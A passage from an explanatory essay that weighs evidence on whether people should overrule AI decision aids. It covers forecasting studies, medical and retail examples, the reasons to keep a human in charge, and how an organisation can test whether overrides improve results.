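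Ming then grouped the people who had used a model by how they used it. The 24 who mostly adopted its answer scored 10.4. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering "50 per cent" every time. Nine others questioned the model and reasoned with it. They scored 3.8, slightly worse than the market's 3.5 but better than any of the four models. A single average for "people with AI" would have hidden these differences. But grouping people after the event can't show that their way of working caused their results, and nine people are too few for firm conclusions.

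The best models are already ahead of those in these studies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, the top AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, though the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. It found the models weaker in its client work but concedes that the sample is small.

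If the institute is right, an ordinary user can do better by overruling such a system only with information it lacks. Being a good forecaster won't be enough, and the positive correlation that Byun and Wilder found between human and model errors makes improving on the system even harder.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some researchers reject the comparison with the aid alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether doctors with AI do better than doctors without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A hospital can use this comparison to decide whether to buy the aid, but not to decide whether doctors should be free to overrule it. The fact that regulators require oversight is also not evidence that oversight works.

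There are other reasons to keep a person in charge, and some of them apply even if the person and the aid together make more mistakes than the aid alone.

The strongest argument for giving a person the final say is that many decisions depend on what people want as well as on what is true. Even if an aid perfectly estimates an operation's chance of success, a patient may refuse the operation because she would rather have a good month at home than a risky year in hospital. A test of accuracy couldn't count her refusal as a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises research on retail forecasts, including a large field experiment in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short. But it also describes a study of bakeries in which the smallest forecast error did not necessarily bring the best business result.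 A baker who thinks running out of bread is worse than having some left over has good reason to bake more than the forecast, but no reason to change the forecast itself. This argument supports letting people choose their own goals, but it doesn't support a doctor who replaces an aid's estimate of a risk with her own estimate from the same data.

Accountability is only a partial reason to give a person the final say. Someone must answer for the decision, but an organisation can do that without letting its staff replace the aid's answers. If the aid is much better than the user, her final say may also add little real responsibility. Douer and Meyer calculated that an ideal user's share of the responsibility becomes small in that case.

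Another reason to give a person the final say is that she can catch the strange case that nobody tested. This is a claim about accuracy in rare cases, so it holds only if people do catch them. Suppose the person and the aid together make five more mistakes per 100 ordinary cases than the aid alone, and each mistake costs £1,000. Over 10,000 cases, the person's final say costs £500,000. It is still worth having if she prevents, on average, at least one £500,000 disaster over the same period. Friesen and colleagues' study of helicopter pilots suggests that people can recognise cases outside an aid's competence, but the pilots did so much better when they weren't shown a ready-made answer.

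People need practice to stay skilled, and Bainbridge thought they could get it in short, regular sessions by hand or on a simulator. Staying skilled does not require them to overrule the aid on live cases where they are usually wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis doesn't show how much skill people could lose, because it measures performance during an experiment, not what people have learned or forgotten a year later.

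### Settling the question for one task

An organisation can test whether its staff should have the final say, provided someone eventually learns the right answers. It needs to compare how well the person alone, the aid alone and the two together do on the same cases. These should resemble the real work and include some of the unusual cases that worry people. Staff should have the information they normally have, including anything the aid doesn't have. They should also have worked with the aid, and learned how its cases turned out, for long enough to know how it tends to perform.

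The organisation should then score the overrides. A case is decisive when the final answer differs from the aid's and exactly one of them is right, and the organisation records which. If the person is right in more of these cases than the aid, her final say is improving the result. When all mistakes are equally serious, cases in which both are right or both are wrong make no difference. If people are right in 60 per cent of decisive cases, researchers need about 200 of them for a good chance of distinguishing that rate from 50 per cent. In the skin disease study, one decision in eight was decisive, so researchers would need about 1,600 decisions in all.

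It also helps to record why the person overruled the aid. Suppose nurses are right in 80 per cent of the decisive cases when they cite something they saw at the bedside, and in 30 per cent when they only read the chart differently. Overruling might then show no benefit in total, and a manager might ban it even though it works well in the bedside cases. Letting nurses overrule only when they have evidence the aid lacks would keep the gains and avoid most of the losses.

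The test should include a version that divides the work between the AI and doctors. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team worked on the study of 227 radiologists, has proposed that the AI read the scans it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. This resembles Lehner and colleagues' user who asks only when she doubts herself, except that the AI's confidence also determines who reads the scan. The division will work only if the AI's confidence is calibrated, and the test would show whether it is.
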